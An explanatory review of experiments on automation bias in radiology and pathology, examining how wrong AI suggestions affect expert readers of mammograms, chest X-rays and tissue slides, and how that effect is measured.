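# Automation bias among expert radiologists given incorrect AI suggestions

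## Reading scans with AI suggestions, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion too much weight, so that users repeat its errors. Psychologists first described it in aviation. Radiology has since become a good place to study it, because no other medical specialty uses as much AI. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Many of these products analyse the same image as the radiologist and suggest an interpretation, so when the suggestion is wrong, the evidence against it is often visible in the image.

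Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, gives a teaching example from breast screening. During a busy session, a radiologist uses software that highlights suspicious areas on each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). On one woman's images, it highlights nothing. The radiologist signs the report as negative without a further close look and misses a small spiculated mass, a lump with spiky edges that is often cancer.

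Conti's case is an illustration, but both parts of it happen in practice. Software can miss obvious cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows a mammogram with a dense mass in the lower right breast that all six human readers caught and the AI system missed. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 17% of the lesions that AI had missed (36 of 210) were "very visible" in retrospect, as were 26% of the lesions that humans had missed.

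Experienced readers can miss cancers they would otherwise catch when the AI fails to flag them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience to read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. The software had missed 14 cancers in the set, far more than a clinic would see in so few cases. The readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI.

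### How a mammogram is read

A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two views of each breast. The person who interprets them, called the reader, is usually a radiologist, but in British screening may also be a trained radiographer or a breast clinician. Readers look for masses, calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and asymmetry between the breasts, then decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The work is repetitive. Readers in programmes such as Germany's interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

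In many countries, radiologists grade their findings on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 means a benign finding, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. (Category 0 is for an incomplete examination and 6 for a cancer already confirmed by biopsy.) In British experiments, readers more often decide whether to recall the patient, and can sometimes express doubt. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) is based on a trial in which readers could also choose "discuss but probably recall" or "discuss but probably no recall".

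One reader may decide alone (single reading), or two may each assess the images (double reading). European guidelines recommend double reading, though Conti notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for it. In the NHS a third reviewer settles disagreements, and in Germany the case may go to a consensus conference. Most experiments on automation bias test readers one at a time, but in British practice the final decision often comes out of a group discussion, according to *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005).

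Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a reader does. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. A reader recalls 8 of the 10, and also recalls 30 of the 990 healthy women. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears, here 960 out of 990, or 97%. Even at that specificity, only 8 of the 38 recalled women have cancer.

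Measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers count as ones the reader should have found. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in MASAI, a large Swedish trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 NHS mammograms, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, against 54.1% for Google's AI system. British readers are not necessarily that much worse, because the NHS figure describes one reader instead of two, and the study followed the women for 39 months, long enough for cancers to surface that were faint or absent at the time of the scan.

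A reader can also be right to recall a woman but suspicious of the wrong spot. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, reviewed several thousand reading reports and found that this happened in about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer. Software is judged more strictly in these studies, since it gets credit for a cancer only if it marks the right place.

### What the software shows, and when

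The oldest form of output is a mark on the image. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which came into mammography in the late 1990s, places marks called prompts on regions that might deserve a second look. One widely used product averaged about two prompts per case, most of them false. Prompts were meant only to direct attention, leaving the reader to judge what was there, but readers did not always use them that way. When Alberdi and colleagues watched readers at work, one said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" but that, having seen it, she would probably recall the woman. Others took the absence of a prompt as evidence that recall was unnecessary.

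Newer systems often attach a suspicion score to each marked region. The software in Taib and colleagues' experiment scored regions from 0 to 100 and displayed only those at 10 or above, so readers could not tell a region scoring 9 from one scoring 0. Scores can reassure readers as well as alarm them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram from that study with three marked regions, scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall when they read it without AI, but only two did so when they saw these low-scoring prompts.

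Other systems assess the whole examination. The software in the Swedish trial rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious regions. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, describe their evaluation in Birmingham of a product that labelled each examination "recall" or "no recall" and marked regions of interest. Software can also suggest a BI-RADS category. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented such categories to readers as an AI system's output, although the experimenters had prepared them (a set-up known as sham AI). The display included a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas supposedly drove the result. Pictures in Imaging Technology News (2023) show the heatmap switched on and off.

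These differences affect what a reader has to do to disagree with the AI. A reader can check a false prompt by looking at the place it marks, but can check a wrong "normal" verdict only by reading the whole examination again.

The point at which readers see the AI's output also varies. In the usual CAD procedure, readers are meant to study the images first, then look at the prompts and revise their assessment if necessary. Readers in the Swedish trial also looked first without marks and then with them, but the risk score had already determined how many people would read the case, with one reader for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software replaced the first reader in some cases, and a radiologist then accepted, dismissed or added to its marks. Researchers have not settled when it is best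 to show AI output. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes further experiments that compare output shown as soon as the examination opens with output shown only on request.

Reading a scan before seeing the software's prompts does not guarantee an independent judgement. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows prompts are coming may lean towards "no recall" on a doubtful case, assuming that a prompt will appear if the finding matters. If none appears, the decision stands, so the software has altered the result even though the reader followed the rules and changed no answer. This is a conjecture, but it would be hard to rule out by comparing readers' answers before and after they see the prompts.

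### From the cockpit to the reading room

Long before radiologists had AI, researchers worried about how people supervise machines. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Control systems took over the routine work and left operators with the hardest part, stepping in when something failed, but also deprived them of the practice they needed to do it. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished three kinds of error: people relying on automation too much (misuse), people ignoring it when it is right (disuse), and designers automating a task without considering the consequences for the people left in charge (abuse).

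Alberdi and colleagues trace "automation bias" to Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers, who used the term in a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight. Linda Skitka's group then found the same pattern among students doing simplified monitoring tasks. Students with an automated aid did better than those without one when the aid worked, but worse when it failed. Many followed the aid even when their other instruments contradicted it, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was imperfect and the other instruments were completely reliable.

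Reading mammograms is like monitoring a cockpit in that both involve spotting a rare and important pattern in a cluttered display. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues reported that screening readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled fewer cancers than similar readers without it, especially where the software had placed no prompt. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such an effect in radiology before. The students in Skitka's experiments could check a perfectly accurate gauge, but a radiologist has only the image, which may be ambiguous. Following a wrong suggestion is therefore not always a failure to look at the obvious.

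Definitions of automation bias differ. Dratsch and colleagues define it as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems, which would include sensible reliance on a very good one. Sánchez adds that the person disregards contradictory information. Alberdi and colleagues define it by whether people make more errors with the aid than without it. None of these definitions specifies how much weight a suggestion deserves, though it usually deserves some.

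Suppose CAD correctly prompts 9 of the 10 cancers among the same 1,000 women and leaves 390 of the 990 healthy women without any prompt. These proportions are close to those Alberdi and colleagues give for the product they studied. Of the 391 women with no prompts, one has cancer, which is about 0.26%, compared with 1% of the whole group. The absence of prompts is therefore evidence against cancer, and a reader who ignored it would lose useful information. But Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD tended to fail on the same cancers that unaided readers found difficult, so the average figure overstates how reassuring a missing prompt should be when the reader is already in doubt. A missing prompt is an even weaker reason to dismiss a mass that the reader can plainly see.

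Automation neglect is the opposite fault. It means giving a suggestion less weight than it deserves, as in Parasuraman and Riley's concept of disuse. Blind deference is the extreme form of over-reliance, in which a reader follows suggestions at about the same rate whether they are right or wrong, even though the evidence for judging them is on the screen. A reader can show some automation bias and still be far from blind deference.

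### Errors of omission and commission

Mosier and her colleagues divided the errors into two types. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reader may clear a woman whose cancer was not flagged, which can delay her treatment. An error of commission occurs when a person acts on wrong advice. Recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt can lead to needless anxiety and biopsies.

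Clearing an unmarked cancer is not an error of omission if the reader could not have seen it anyway. After the 2004 experiments, six senior readers re-examined the 30 cancers in the test set, knowing where each one was. The researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram.

The two types also fit prompts better than verdicts. If software grades a cancer as BI-RADS 2 and the reader agrees, the error is a commission by Mosier's definition, because the reader followed wrong advice, but the cancer goes undetected, as it would after an omission. Knowable Magazine instead calls trusting a machine's oversights "automation complacency". It is clearer to describe the suggestion itself. A false-negative suggestion calls a diseased case normal or fails to mark the lesion, and a false-positive suggestion flags disease where there is none.

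### What makes a reader an expert

Studies in this field routinely describe their participants as experienced or expert, but they use different measures of expertise. The most common is years in practice. The 12 radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* had between 4 and 32 years of experience, with a median of 12. Years in practice are a poor guide to reading volume, however, because someone who reads hundreds of screening images a week will soon have seen far more cancers than a colleague who reads mammograms occasionally. Another measure is professional rank. The British CAD trial classed its 30 consultant radiologists as highly qualified and its 20 radiographers and breast clinicians as less so, although all 50 were experienced in screening.

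Measured accuracy is closer to what most people mean by skill. Alberdi and colleagues calculated each reader's "effectiveness" as sensitivity minus the share of healthy women wrongly recalled. The reader in the example above would score 80% minus 3%, or 77%. More than two-thirds of the readers in the British trial scored below 60%. In the 2004 experiment, 19 active screening readers saw the same 24 visible cancers without any software, and their sensitivity ranged from 58% to 92%. Working in breast screening evidently does not show how good a reader is. Test scores are an imperfect guide too, since Alberdi and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists' accuracy on a test set correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic.

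Experience with the software is separate from expertise in mammography. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that Taib and colleagues' readers knew mammography well but had had limited exposure to AI. By contrast, the readers who used CAD in the 2004 experiment had all worked with the same product in the earlier trial. Observers of that trial noticed that readers gradually formed expectations about what the software would and would not prompt, and read with those expectations in mind. They had learned that it was very sensitive, and no one warned them that it was less so on the new test set, where it missed 20 of the 30 cancers.

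## How wrong suggestions are planted and how their effect is measured

To find out whether a wrong AI suggestion misled a reader, researchers have to compare the reader's decision after seeing it with the decision they would have made without it. Good AI systems make few mistakes, so experimenters usually have to supply the wrong suggestions themselves. A reader can see a scan for the first time only once, so the unaided decision has to come from another session or another reader.

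### Where the wrong suggestions come from

Some experimenters invent the AI output. For *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. A member of the research team had chosen every result and made 12 of the 90 wrong, but the radiologists believed they were trying out a different AI program in each of these three sessions.

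With sham AI, experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, in which direction and on which images. They can also show the same image with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, so that the difficulty of the image cannot explain why their answers differ. Bernstein and colleagues instead showed the wrong result for the same 12 X-rays in every AI session.

The method works only if readers believe in the system. Bernstein and colleagues told their readers that each program scored above 0.85 on a standard accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which was true of the invented results. They also said they would compare the radiologists' performance, but never did. One of the six radiologists doubted the story and guessed that the experimenters were interested in the radiologist's own behaviour, so they left that person out of the analysis. This is a reasonable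 precaution, but it could exaggerate the effect if suspicious readers also check advice most carefully. All six radiologists also coauthored the paper, so they were not a random sample of the profession.

Invented mistakes may also differ from real ones. A made-up system can label an obvious tumour normal when no commercial product would. Error rates can be unrealistic too. In the Cologne mammography experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, according to Sánchez.

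A second approach is to corrupt part of a working system's output, for instance by deleting the mark on a cancer or adding one to healthy tissue. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cite a similar experiment, in which experts labelled dividing cells in tissue images with computer help and let through many false labels that the researchers had inserted. The display and most of the output can stay genuine, which makes the deception easier to sustain. But a cancer that the software originally marked is probably easier to see than one it would miss by itself, so deleting the mark can reduce readers' detection rate more than a real miss would.

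In the third approach, experimenters run a real system on many images and build a test set in which a large share of the images are ones the system got wrong. Taib and colleagues did this with their 14 missed cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 test set was similar. The mistakes are realistic, and the experimenters don't have to lie about where the output came from. But they cannot choose which images the system gets wrong, and those images tend to be hard for people too, which makes some common measures of automation bias misleading.

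### Four measures, one set of data

A recent trial in lung pathology is useful here because its published counts are complete enough to compare the main measures, although pathologists diagnose disease from tissue slides instead of scans. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart. They saw the AI model's predicted diagnosis in one round only. Half had the AI in the first round and half in the second. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue and working out which organ a tumour had spread from.

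AI raised the pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. The model alone was right 97.7% of the time. All eight pathologists read the 15 cases the model got wrong, so 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI (one reading is one pathologist's diagnosis of one case) came with a wrong prediction.

The table applies four measures to these readings. The results follow from the trial's published counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
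|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Aided accuracy when the AI is right − aided accuracy when it is wrong | 93.3% − 21.7% = 71.6 points |
| Accuracy loss | Unaided accuracy − aided accuracy, both on the wrongly advised cases | 28.3% − 21.7% = 6.7 points (after rounding) |
| Overturn rate | Right unaided but wrong with AI ÷ all right unaided, on the wrongly advised cases | 12 ÷ 34 = 35.3% |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the wrong suggestion ÷ all wrong suggestions | 93 ÷ 120 = 77.5% |

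The results range from 7 to 78, although all four describe the same pathologists looking at the same slides.

The agreement rate makes the pathologists look the most deferential, but most of the agreement was there without any influence from the AI. Guo and colleagues write that pathologists "adopted the erroneous label" in 77.5% of these readings. In 81 of the 93 matching readings, however, the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without AI. Only 12 were right without it and wrong with it. Three of the four tasks offered only two answers, so a pathologist who was wrong unaided must have given the same wrong answer as the AI. In those tasks, diagnoses matched the AI's mistakes in 45 of 64 readings when its answer was on the screen and in 39 of 64 when the pathologists worked unaided.

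Some researchers still count any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does this in a breast-imaging experiment with doctors in specialist training.

The accuracy gap has the same weakness. Without AI, the pathologists were right in 84.5% of readings of the cases the model got right and 28.3% of readings of the cases it got wrong, a gap of 56.2 points. Showing them the model's predictions widened the gap by 15.5 points, and more than half of that increase came from higher accuracy on the cases the model got right. A study that reported only the resulting 71.6-point gap would mostly be measuring how difficult the cases were.

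Some of these cases seem to have been misleading in themselves. In the tasks with two possible answers, unaided pathologists got 25 of the 64 readings right, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing. The same pattern appears outside pathology. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. In cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer made the same mistake as the AI 53% of the time.

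Even when experimenters invent the AI's mistakes, radiologists may make the same mistakes without the AI if the images are confusing. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists working alone asked for unnecessary follow-up in 51% of readings of the healthy patients whom the sham AI would later call abnormal. With the false "Abnormal" label, the figure was between 80% and 86%. The label clearly had an effect, but counting only agreement with the AI would greatly overstate it.

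### What counts as a changed mind

Accuracy loss and the overturn rate both avoid this mistake by using the unaided readings as a baseline, but they measure different things. The accuracy loss in the lung trial was small partly because the pathologists got most of these cases wrong even without the AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. The overturn rate includes only cases that the pathologist had read correctly unaided. About a third of those readings became wrong when the AI was wrong.

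The AI may not have caused all 12 errors, because people who read a difficult slide twice sometimes give different answers. In 20 readings, pathologists were right without AI and wrong with it even though the AI's prediction was correct. In another four, they were wrong without AI and right with it despite a wrong prediction. Half the pathologists also did the AI round first, so "overturned" means only that the two rounds differed, not always that someone abandoned a correct opinion.

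This matters most for the overturn rate, because it includes only readings that were right the first time. Some of those were lucky guesses, and a few would have gone wrong on a second reading even without AI. Accuracy loss is less affected because changes in the two directions partly cancel. Twelve readings got worse and four got better, a net loss of eight out of 120. The best remedy would be to have readers judge the same cases twice without AI and subtract the changes seen there.

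Accuracy loss and the overturn rate don't capture the harm done when the AI repeats a reader's own mistake and makes the reader more confident in it. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues call this false confirmation. They cite a study of doctors assessing the risk of recurrent ear infections, in which almost none revised a wrong decision once the AI had agreed with it. Both measures are zero in such cases because the readers do no worse than they would have alone, but an independent second opinion might have led them to correct the mistake.

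### A test for blind deference

To test for blind deference, researchers should set aside readings in which the reader already agreed with the AI, because nobody can tell whether such a reader followed the suggestion or simply reached the same conclusion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to plain agreement and describes an alternative, the share of people who switch from their initial answer to the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) splits the switches according to whether the AI was right. This gives two rates:

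- Following right advice = switches to a right suggestion ÷ all readings in which the reader was wrong and the AI was right.
- Following wrong advice = switches to a wrong suggestion ÷ all readings in which the reader was right and the AI was wrong.

If a reader follows correct and incorrect suggestions at about the same rate, and that rate is well above zero, the reader is deferring blindly. If both rates are near zero, the reader is ignoring the AI. If the reader follows correct suggestions much more often than incorrect ones, the reader can tell them apart at least some of the time.

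In the lung trial, pathologists who had been wrong unaided gave the right answer with correct AI advice in 473 of 797 readings (59%). Those who had been right unaided gave the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 34 (35%). So they did not defer blindly, although they accepted a good number of the AI's mistakes. The 35% figure is very uncertain because the 34 readings came from at most 15 cases, and one unusual case could account for as many as eight of them.

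Berger and colleagues found a smaller gap across their ten datasets, which include about 41,000 decisions by experts and laypeople. When the AI contradicted people's initial judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were poor at telling right advice from wrong, but they were also reluctant to take either, which is different from blind deference even though both lead to errors.

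Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two problems. One quantity describes how readily a person follows advice in general. The other, usually written *d′*, describes how well the person distinguishes right advice from wrong:

*d′* = *z*(rate of following right advice) − *z*(rate of following wrong advice)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who defers blindly has a *d′* of zero. Berger and colleagues' averages give about 0.4 and the lung trial about 0.6. Both are low compared with the score of 2 for someone who followed right advice 84% of the time and wrong advice 16% of the time.

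In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time, people overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Similarly, a safeguard that only makes readers more sceptical would reduce the overturn rate without improving their judgement, and they would ignore more good advice.

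A reader who was wrong the first time may get the case right on a second look without help, but the calculation would still attribute the correction to the AI. Second readings without AI would help with this problem too.

### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Another pathology experiment shows how much the measured effect depends on the denominator. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experts, almost all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing the threshold is 25%, and a sample below it can produce a falsely reassuring result.

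The experts made an estimate for each of the 20 images alone and then again two weeks later with a real AI system's prediction. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made larger mistakes on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold.

In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, the expert's estimate crossed the threshold to the AI's side. This change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct estimate wrong in 38. By that standard the AI did more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

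The researchers divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. This is not the overturn rate described above, because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the expert was wrong to begin with. Neither kind could have gone from right to wrong on the AI's advice. The equivalent figure in the lung trial is 12 out of 5,264, or 0.2%, which is the product of three numbers:

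share of wrong suggestions × share of those cases the reader gets right alone × overturn rate = 2.3% × 28.3% × 35.3% ≈ 0.2%

The lung trial's figure is so low mainly because its model was seldom wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the tumour-cell experiment, notes that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other branches of medicine, and takes the similarity as a sign that automation bias is robust. But rates calculated in this way depend heavily on how often the system errs, so similar rates may result from very different behaviour.

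The experts had only ten seconds for half the images in each round. Overturned judgements were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With 19 estimates in each group and a wide spread within both, that difference could easily be chance.

There is better evidence that the experts leaned on the AI more when they were short of time. Since they gave percentages instead of yes-or-no answers, the researchers could measure how far each estimate moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

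weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − initial estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. They found an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

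The experts also gave more weight to better advice. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap would probably appear even if the experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, because an expert whose first estimate was badly off is likely to do better on a second attempt, and so move closer to an accurate AI prediction. The 0.30 is perhaps more informative, because it suggests that bad advice still influenced experts who had started out nearer the truth.

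### Order, memory and other complications

Rosbach and colleagues, Taib and colleagues, and Bernstein and colleagues all put the unaided session before any session with AI, so the effects of practice or boredom can't be separated from the effect of the AI. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order. When they compared only the first-round readings, in which no pathologist had seen the cases before, the overall benefit of AI was about the same. However, that comparison covered overall accuracy, not the 120 readings in which the AI advice was wrong.

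Readers may also remember the images from an earlier session. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of lighting conditions, cites 2011 research in which people clearly recognised radiology images they had recently seen, and it left more than six months between sessions. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* suggests that seven weeks should be enough, along with varying the order of images and conditions. The gap was two weeks in the tumour-cell experiment, four in the lung trial and six in Taib and colleagues' study. Readers who remember their own unaided answer will tend to repeat it when they see the AI's suggestion, and those who saw the AI's answer first may carry it into the unaided session. Both make the two sessions look more alike, so memory is more likely to shrink the measured effect than to create it.

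Small samples are harder to avoid, because specialists' time is scarce. After excluding the suspicious radiologist, Bernstein and colleagues had five readers and four cancers falsely labeled "Normal", which gave 20 readings per session. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without false AI findings, and each of the three experience groups contributed 30 of these readings per condition. These readings are not independent, because one careless reader or misleading scan affects several of them.

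Test conditions may also change how readers treat the AI. Someone who catches it making several mistakes in an hour may start to distrust it, while someone who has used a reliable product for months may have stopped looking for errors. Test sets also usually contain far more disease than real screening does. No patient depends on the answer, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been less careful than at work. Bernstein and colleagues note that their radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration and were probably less tired than during a clinical shift, which could have made them more careful.

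## Wrong verdicts on mammograms, chest X-rays and brain scans

In an experiment led from Cologne, radiologists did far worse on mammograms where a supposed AI system gave the wrong answer, even if they had been reading mammograms for a decade. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms with the system's help. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

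| Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Accounts of the experiment differ on how experienced the five experts were. The times in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, which lists just under 11 years for the experts. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) lists 15.2 years, and *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, lists more than 15. The longer figures probably cover their whole careers in radiology. AuntMinnie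 also lists 5.4 years for the middle group, which would fit radiologists who had read mammograms for only the last 13 months.

The experts' 45.5% accuracy is based on very few decisions. Five readers and 12 mammograms make 60 ratings, but no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 45.5%. The figure does match 25 out of 55, and the other two groups' figures also fit 11 mammograms per reader, so one mammogram was probably left out of the scoring. A single answer would then change the experts' average by almost two percentage points. The variation among the five readers gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 57%, which doesn't account for how the result might differ with another set of mammograms.

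The inexperienced readers may have deferred to the AI almost blindly. They gave its answer 79.7% of the time when it was right and a wrong answer 80.2% of the time when it was wrong. If all those wrong answers matched the AI's, they agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often. The experts agreed with 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart at least some of the time.

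The researchers also scored how strongly readers leaned towards the AI's suggestion when its category was too high, which can lead to a needless biopsy. The inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, the middle group 2.4 and the experts 1.2. The accuracy figures in the table combine these cases with ones where the AI's category was too low, which could hide a cancer. If the experts mostly resisted the high suggestions, many of their errors may have come from the low ones.

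According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers rated their own skill with BI-RADS at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10, although it had been wrong on 12 of the 50 mammograms. Readers who trust the AI so much more than themselves have good reason to follow it, and will then see few signs that it makes mistakes.

### How much of the gap the wrong suggestions caused

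Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compared each reader's results with right and wrong suggestions. This seems too generous. The right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, and the radiologists never read any of them without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The experts' 37-point gap could therefore have three sources:

gap = help from right suggestions + difference in difficulty + harm from wrong suggestions

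Suppose the experts, working alone, would have correctly graded 75% of the mammograms that came with right suggestions and 65% of those that came with wrong ones. The right suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and the wrong ones would have lowered it by 19.5. The other 10 points of the gap between the two sets would come from the difference in difficulty.

Nobody measured the experts' unaided accuracy on the wrongly labelled mammograms, which is the only other figure needed to calculate the harm. The table shows how much harm different values would imply.

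| Experts' unaided accuracy on the wrongly labelled mammograms | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| 82.3% | 36.8 points |
| 70% | 24.5 points |
| 60% | 14.5 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points |

For half the gap to remain, the experts would have had to get about 64% of these mammograms right by themselves.

Two findings suggest that their unaided accuracy was below 82%. When the AI's suggestions were correct, readers with five months of mammography experience did almost as well as readers with nearly 11 years, which suggests that the beginners, at least, were taking many of their answers from the AI. Choosing the exact BI-RADS category is also hard. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), radiologists with more than 10 years' experience had a macro-F1 score of only 51.1% without AI. Macro-F1 gives rare categories as much weight as common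 ones, so it is not directly comparable with a percentage of correct answers, and the images were different.

Some of the errors may not have mattered to a patient. Grading a mammogram 1 instead of 2 is an error if the categories must match exactly, but both mean there is nothing suspicious. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* therefore counted categories 1 and 2 as the same answer, and did the same with 4 and 5.

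In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, case difficulty accounted for most of the 71.6-point gap, and the wrong predictions accounted for only 6.7 points. If the proportion were the same in Cologne, the wrong suggestions would have caused a loss of about 3 points. That estimate is probably far too low, because the lung cases were ones that a very accurate model had got wrong, while the Cologne researchers chose which mammograms to mislabel. They could have chosen easy ones, in which case the harm would be greater than 37 points.

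*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, cites the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers are prone to automation bias. Automation bias is the most likely explanation of the result, but the experiment does not establish that wrong suggestions lowered experts' accuracy by 37 points, and the true drop could be half that or less.

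### "Normal" and "Abnormal" on chest X-rays

In a Rhode Island experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked five radiologists to decide from chest X-rays whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan, and measured their performance with and without AI. The sham AI gave 12 wrong results, labeling four patients with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal".

In one of the three AI sessions, the experimenters told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said it would be deleted. In the third, they said it would be kept, and the software also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever its result was "Abnormal". The table covers only the 12 patients with wrong AI results and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

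| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients referred for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| AI result kept | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Each figure in the middle column is based on 20 readings, and each figure in the right-hand column on 40. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't correspond to whole numbers of patients. The radiologists missed at most about one cancer in 20 readings without AI, and about four to seven with it.

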